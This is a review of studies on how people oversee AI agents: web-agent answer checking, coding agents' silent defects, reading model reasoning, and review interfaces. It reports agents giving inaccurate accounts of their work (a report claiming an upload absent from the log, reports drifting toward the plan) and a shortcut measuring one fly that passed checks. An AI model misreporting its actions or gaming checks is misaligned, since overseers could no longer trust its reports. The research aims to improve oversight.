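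Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that the green ticks may have contributed, because they are easy to see and sometimes wrong. People also tended to check what was easy to verify, such as a calculation or whether a screenshot matched the text, and then missed an error elsewhere. One participant said they could check individual facts but not whether the agent's search was complete. Many participants did the task themselves in the browser, which may have reduced the difference between the interfaces.

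Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern with HANSEL, a system that reopens the web pages behind an agent's answer with the original filters and search terms in place. Fourteen people used it for half of their tasks. For the other half, they had the agent's answer and links to its sources. The step-by-step log was available for all tasks. On tasks they got right, people took an average of 130 seconds with HANSEL and 168 without it, a clearer gain than in the Magentic-UI study. They gave correct final answers in 46 of 56 trials with HANSEL and 42 of 56 without it. When the agent was wrong, they still answered correctly in 19 of 28 trials with HANSEL and 17 of 28 without it. Both differences in accuracy are small and could easily be due to chance.

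HANSEL also gives some idea of how well a program can choose the evidence, which the Magentic-UI researchers had chosen by hand. A language model found 86% of the pages that human annotators considered necessary. Its instructions were to leave out blocked pages and abandoned plans. This shortens the display, but in a task like the aquarium question, a failed search for the youth price might be the best clue that the final figure contains a guess.

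### One fly in place of the group

A correct answer can also hide a fault in how the agent reached it. For a report from the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh observed a computational biology laboratory that tests coding agents on ordinary research tasks. One task was to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a small light on and off. The laboratory calculates an average for each fly and then averages those figures across the group, but the agent used one fly to represent them all.

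The agent had measured only one fly, which happened to move at close to the average speed, so the results fell within the accepted range. The team discovered the shortcut only when it reviewed how the agent had produced them. For example, if five flies moved at 4, 7, 10, 13 and 16 millimetres per second, their average would be 10, and an agent that measured only the third fly would also report 10. In the next experiment, the agent might measure only the slowest fly and report a speed below the average.

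A process view can hide this kind of shortcut too. A flowchart with a box for "calculate average speed" would have done so, because the reviewers needed to see which data went into the average. A specification could have exposed the fault, but only if someone had thought to include the requirement to average each fly separately.

The team also debated how much of the method to include in an agent's instructions. With sparse instructions, the agent had to fill in more of the method itself, which made its assumptions easier to see. Detailed instructions could supply so much of the solution that success would be weak evidence of the agent's ability. Other scientists would also not want to spell out every step before delegating a task. In one small experiment, the agent did slightly worse with sparse instructions but cost more to run with detailed ones.

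Another fault was harder to see. An agent had to label each video frame by whether a fly's leg was on the ground or moving. The programming language Python numbers items from zero and MATLAB numbers them from one, so an agent that moves data between them can shift every label by one frame. The code runs without an error and the chart still looks plausible. The lead researcher's first check was to plot the left and right legs, which should alternate when a fly walks. Some serious mistakes are quickly visible in that plot, but the legs would still alternate if the labels were one frame late.

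Fieldwork in one laboratory can show how such failures arise, but it doesn't measure how often reviewers catch them. Passi and Singh recommend that developers let users click on part of an answer to see the steps behind it. The interface in the third Magentic-UI study already had such links, and people caught no more errors with it. Links help people who know what to look for, as the biologists did when they recognised the shortcut because they knew how the laboratory calculates an average. An ordinary user of a web agent may not have that knowledge.

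### Reports that agents write about themselves

In everyday use, the first account a person reads of an agent's work is often the agent's own. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared agents' final reports with their action logs in 5,115 real coding sessions. A typical session had 59 actions and a report with four claims. On average, a report referred to 9.4% of the session's actions.

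Reports can reasonably leave out most actions, because many are routine. Unsupported claims are the more serious problem. When the researchers checked a sample by hand, they found a report that the agent had uploaded its changes, although the log contained no upload command. Someone who read only the report would have had no reason to doubt it.

The researchers also asked whether reports describe what the agent did or what it had planned to do. They converted the plan, the log and the report into sequences of action types, such as reading or writing a file, and calculated:

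drift = (LCS(report, plan) − LCS(report, log)) / length of report

LCS is the length of the longest series of actions that appears in both sequences in the same order. Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run a test, but never runs the test. If its report mentions all three actions, the report matches three actions in the plan and two in the log, so drift is (3 − 2) / 3, or about 0.33.

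Drift was positive in 38.7% of sessions, meaning that the report matched more of the plan than of the log. Drift rose as agents departed further from their plans (correlation 0.55), but part of this relationship follows from the definition. Drift can't be positive if the log contains every planned action in the planned order. This weakens the correlation as evidence that agents rewrite events to fit their plans. The study had no human readers, so it doesn't show how many people such reports mislead.

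### How people read a model's reasoning

Many models also write out reasoning before they answer. A reviewer can use this text to look for mistakes or to understand why the model reached its answer, and studies suggest that people are much better at finding mistakes.

*Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025) reports a test in which 125 people looked for errors in solutions to math problems. They found 73.5% of the errors when the solutions were shown as plain text, and between 80.6% and 85.6% with three interactive formats, of which a graph of the steps did best. These results are more encouraging than those for web agents, perhaps because a mistake in a written calculation is visible on the screen, while the evidence of a web agent's mistake may be on a page it never opened. The detection rates don't show whether people also flagged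 more correct steps as errors.

In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested whether readers understand how one sentence of reasoning leads to another. They used text that the models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 had written while solving simple arithmetic problems. To check whether one sentence influenced a later one, they deleted only the earlier sentence and had the model write the later one again. If its meaning changed, the deleted sentence counted as an influence.

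Eighty people with university degrees answered 50 questions each. Each question asked which one of four earlier sentences had influenced a target sentence, and included a hint about how the target would change without that sentence. Participants could earn a bonus for a high score. They chose correctly 29% of the time, when guessing would give 25%, and the best score was 48%. Spending longer on a question did not help. Even when at least half of the participants agreed on an answer, they were right only about 40% of the time.

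One problem involved a runner who does three 60-metre sprints three times a week. The target sentence, "Each sprint is 60 meters," depended on the earlier sentence "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." When the researchers removed that earlier sentence, the model started to plan what to calculate first instead. A reader might guess that the target depended on an earlier sentence that repeated the distance, but the model could do without the repetition because the distance also appeared in the problem itself.

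Levy and colleagues measured what determines the model's next sentence, which differs from what justifies its answer. A reader could fail this test and still notice an arithmetic error, such as 3 × 60 = 150. But the result is a good reason to distrust a reviewer's explanation of a model's choice when it is based only on reading the model's text. The result may depend on the model, since participants scored 38% on DeepSeek-R1's text and 21% on Qwen-3's.

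Summaries of the reasoning are easier to read but may not be better evidence. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), people rated DeepSeek-R1's original reasoning as harder to understand than summaries or later explanations of it. These ratings measure how well people felt they understood the text, not whether they could find an error in it.

A model can give a correct answer even when its reasoning is faulty. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026), researchers trained models on problems paired with the reasoning for other, unrelated problems. The models still solved 82% of problems similar to those in their training, although their reasoning was never valid. A reviewer who rejected every answer with invalid reasoning would have rejected all of those correct answers.

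## Agent-written code that passes its checks

Code usually comes with a way to test it, whereas a web agent's answer seldom does. Automated tests run a program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones, and many projects require new code to pass them before it is merged. The reviewer then sees that the code passed, but that result reflects only what the tests cover. It can't reveal a silent defect, a fault that leaves every visible check passing.

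*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) measured how often programmers find silent defects in code an agent has just written for them. Thirty-six people with at least basic Python skills each completed six short tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks and had a silent defect in two. In the other two, it had an obvious fault that made the checks fail, and a comment beside the failed checks explained the problem.

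Participants could reread the requirements at any time, edit the code, run it on their own inputs and question the agent. Their code had to pass the checks before they could hand it in, but they could not see what was in them. Participants were told that the checks covered only basic functions and that passing them did not guarantee that the code met every requirement.

### A refund that disappeared

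In the billing task, participants needed a program that works out each member's total from approved charges, refunds and cancellations. The agent's code treated a refund as a cancellation, so it ignored the refund instead of subtracting it:

correct total = approved charges − refunds

faulty total = approved charges

If a member has one approved charge of $80, both versions give a total of $80. If a participant adds a cancelled charge of $30, both still give $80, because cancelled charges don't count. This tests a real requirement but doesn't show how the code handles refunds. A test with an $80 charge and an $80 refund exposes the fault, because the total should be zero but the faulty code gives $80. A participant could also find the fault by reading the code.

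Billing turned out to be the easiest of the six tasks.

| Task | What the silent defect did | Defects resolved |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicts | Merged back-to-back classes as if they overlapped | 1 of 12 |
| Attendance | Left people who attended several classes off all but one list | 3 of 12 |
| Equipment | Kept a machine's first reading in the log, not its latest | 4 of 12 |
| Waitlist | Kept a member's first listed request, not the earliest | 5 of 11 |
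| Tags | Treated "HIIT" and "hiit" as different tags | 6 of 12 |
| Billing | Ignored refunds | 9 of 12 |

In the conflicts task, the code used "less than or equal to" where it needed "less than". The defect appeared only when one class ended at the exact moment the next began.

Participants resolved 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. Without the billing task, the figure would have been 32%. The average therefore depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose, and we can't use it to estimate how often programmers miss silent defects in general. A third of the tasks in this experiment had a silent defect, which is probably far more than in most real projects, and people tend to be worse at spotting defects when they are rare. But some participants said they would have checked more carefully if the work had mattered.

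### Where the reviews broke down

Dissanayake and colleagues used participants' messages, test runs and edits to trace how far each review got.

| How far the review got | Tasks with a silent defect |
|---|---|
| Relied on the required checks alone | 6 |
| Made only general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Examined a plausible risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
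| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect after examining the relevant requirement | 26 |
| Fixed the defect by another route | 2 |

Participants went beyond the required checks in 65 of the 71 tasks. But in 29 of the 43 failures, they never examined a risk specific to the task. Many of their extra checks were general, such as asking the agent to "check" its code, which leaves the agent to decide what might be wrong with it.

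The last three rows total 32 recognised defects, a detection rate of 45%. The five cases of unrecognised evidence are a warning for designers, because these participants had output in front of them that showed the fault. The boundaries between the rows are approximate, since two researchers who independently coded a sample agreed on 75% of it.

Participants did two rounds of three tasks and saw their results after the first round. They resolved 10 of 36 silent defects in the first round and 18 of 35 in the second. They were no more likely to add their own checks in the second round, but their checks more often led them to recognise the defect. Everyone saw their results, so the experiment can't separate the effect of this feedback from the effect of practice. One participant said the results suggested "a trap in the questions", a suspicion programmers may not have at work.

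### Confidence, time and skill

On a scale of 1 to 5, participants rated their confidence that the code met every requirement. In 34 of the 43 failures (79%), they gave a 4 or 5. Average confidence was only slightly higher when they had resolved the defect than when they had not (4.30 versus 4.12 in the first round, and 4.22 versus 3.94 in the second). A team that rechecked only the code its programmers doubted would have missed most of these defects.

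People's ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative. Sixteen participants resolved one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated their checking 0.93 points more thorough for the one they resolved. But they gave these ratings afterwards, so finding the defect may have made them feel more thorough.

Tasks took 10.8 minutes on average when participants caught the defect and 5.8 when they missed it. Participants who found a defect also had to repair it and test the repair, so the difference doesn't show that five more minutes would have helped the others. The billing task had the highest success rate and the shortest average time.

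Programming skill made a clearer difference. Beginners resolved 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents had no detectable relationship with success. That makes sense for a fault like the missing refund, since knowing how to direct an agent doesn't help someone see how the code handles refunds.

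Dissanayake and colleagues do not report how often participants wrongly "corrected" sound code, so we cannot calculate the participants' sensitivity (d′). *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) reports a related experiment that does allow this calculation, in which 86 programmers judged assertions written by a language model. An assertion is a line of code that raises an error if a stated condition is false, so it works as a small test. Participants correctly judged 74% of the sound assertions and 49% of the faulty ones, with confidence of about 4 out of 5 for both. If rejecting an assertion counts as an objection, d′ was about 0.6 and the threshold (c) about 0.3, which means that participants could only weakly tell sound assertions from faulty ones and leaned towards accepting both.

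In one of the paper's examples, incorrect code can pass the model's assertion. The function should return true if any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given limit. The assertion checks the result only when it is true, so a function that always returned false would pass. The assertion also skips pairs of equal numbers, so if a list contains 2.0 twice and no other close pair, it reports an error even though the function correctly returns true.

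Explanations in plain language did not improve accuracy overall. People were less accurate with explanations that misdescribed the assertion than with exact ones, and the misdescriptions raised their average confidence to 4.25, compared with 3.99 with no explanation. This matters because agents often write both the code and its tests. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) argues that such tests are no longer independent evidence. An agent that misunderstands refunds may write a test that expects the program to ignore them.

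### After a visible failure

Participants could hardly overlook the obvious faults, because they could not move on until the checks passed. Overall, finding such a fault did not make them more careful afterwards. They resolved 39% of the silent defects that came before the obvious fault in the same round, and about the same share of those that came after it.

The timing seemed to matter, however. Participants resolved the silent defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came immediately after the obvious fault, but in 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. This could be because a failure makes reviewers alert and one success is enough to make them careless again, but these results don't establish that.

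The evidence for this is thin. The 11 tasks came from only six people. The two groups also faced different mixtures of tasks, and only two tasks appeared in both. The difference remained statistically significant after an adjustment for difficulty, but Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive rather than conclusive.

Fading alertness also can't fully explain a rate as low as 9%, because losing the benefit of an earlier failure should return people to their usual rate, not put them far below it. Perhaps the correct code made them unusually trusting, or perhaps these six people and their tasks were unrepresentative. The 39% is also an imperfect measure of the usual rate, because half of those tasks were in the second round, after participants had encountered an obvious fault in the first. A better test would give everyone the same silent defect and randomly vary how many correct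 tasks came before it.

Real projects show signs of a similar decline. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' code, and found that they approved more of it as they gained experience. That could mean they became less careful, but reviewers should also approve more if the agents' code improves.

### Shortcuts in everyday work

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers, most of them highly experienced, who regularly used agents in their jobs. Twelve worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did. The developers seldom watched an agent while it worked. They mostly reviewed the finished code, and described four shortcuts:

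- They treated the agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it had done.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the code and the agent's explanations for signs of trouble.
- They trusted the agent when they were working with unfamiliar tools or languages.

Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations to the volume of code, not laziness. Developers find it harder to read code they did not write, and when they ask an agent to fix something, they have to review the code again in case the agent changed something else. One developer, whose code had to work within a larger system, instead read and approved every line.

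One developer made a serious argument for the second shortcut, saying that nobody needs to read the code if people take full responsibility for the tests and the tests capture everything the product should do. This would work for the billing program if someone thought of testing a refund. But Kaufman and colleagues' results suggest that people also struggle to judge the tests, especially faulty ones.

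Trusting the agent in unfamiliar areas seems more dangerous. One developer released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after reading every line and deciding it all "looked legit". The link between skill and detection in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment suggests that silent defects are especially likely to go unnoticed in this kind of review.

The interviews can't measure how many faults these shortcuts let through. Surveys suggest that many developers want more than passing checks. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, 63% of 203 developers said they compared an agent's code with the requirements, while 38% said they relied on automated tests. But 69% of those who answered a related question agreed that line-by-line review can't keep up with the amount of code agents write.

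Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, surveyed 239 people who had reviewed code. Two-thirds wanted AI-written code to pass its tests before they started reviewing it, so they still expected to review code that passed. If the tests passed, 52.3% of respondents would probably accept a person's refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does) without further explanation, compared with only 19.7% for an AI's. The question about AI code always came second and had slightly different wording, so the real gap may be smaller.

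These answers are self-reported. In the silent-defect experiment, participants also did more than look at the pass mark in 92% of cases, yet they missed more than half of the defects.

### What a screen could show besides a pass mark

Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that a screen could explain what the passing checks establish and highlight the requirements they don't test. In the billing task, the line "Refunds: not tested" would have pointed participants towards the right test. But all participants used the same display, so the experiment can't show how many more defects such a line would help people catch.

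Mutation testing could find some of these gaps automatically by making small changes to the code and rerunning the tests. If it changes how the code handles refunds and every test still passes, the tests don't cover refunds. It can't find a requirement that the agent left out entirely, because there is no code to change. Someone has to find those omissions by comparing the tests with the original requirements.

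*Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) proposes a more complete report, which links each requirement to its evidence and lists what remains unverified. A person approves the requirements before the agent starts and gets the report afterward. The paper recommends this over a single verdict because independent tests also blocked correct programs. In almost all of these cases the tests were invalid, as many were in SWE-bench Verified. A reviewer who can see which tests are in dispute, and why, can settle such cases quickly.

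It is uncertain whether people would catch more faults with reports like this. *Software Delegation Contracts* (2026) measured how easy agents' work is to review, but language models did all 192 reviews, and the paper calls a repeat with people its most important next step. The green ticks in the Magentic-UI study are a reason for caution. A line such as "Refunds: tested" could give false reassurance if the test is poor, because it would probably look just as convincing as a line backed by a good test.

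Researchers have tested at least two other designs with programmers. *Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming* (Ferdowsi, Huang and colleagues, 2023) tested an editor that shows the values a program produces at each line as it runs. In one task, participants needed code to find the most common pair of neighbouring letters in a text and settle ties alphabetically. None of the AI's five suggestions was fully correct. Three of the nine participants without the live values accepted faulty code, while none of the eight with them did. This difference could easily be due to chance. One of the three had relied on an incorrect comment in the code that it settled ties alphabetically.

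The sample text in that task contained a tie, so the live values could expose the fault. In the billing task, the values would have looked correct until someone entered a refund. Displaying live values makes a fault easier to see, but the reviewer still has to choose an input that triggers it.

*LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation* (2024) describes a system that helps with that choice by using tests to clarify what the user wants. For the billing program, it might prompt the user to confirm whether an $80 charge and an $80 refund should add up to zero. In a study with 15 programmers, people who used the system were significantly more likely to judge AI-written code correctly and reported less mental effort. This is the most encouraging result for an alternative to the pass mark, but the study was small, and the system can help only if it generates a test for the right case.

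No published experiment appears to have tested whether a list of untested requirements helps people find silent defects. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) calls for controlled experiments on review screens that measure both what reviewers prefer and whether they verify the AI's output. Researchers could run one with the billing task, randomly giving programmers a pass mark alone, a pass mark with a list of untested requirements, or a question about the refund. They would also need to include some correct programs to count false alarms.
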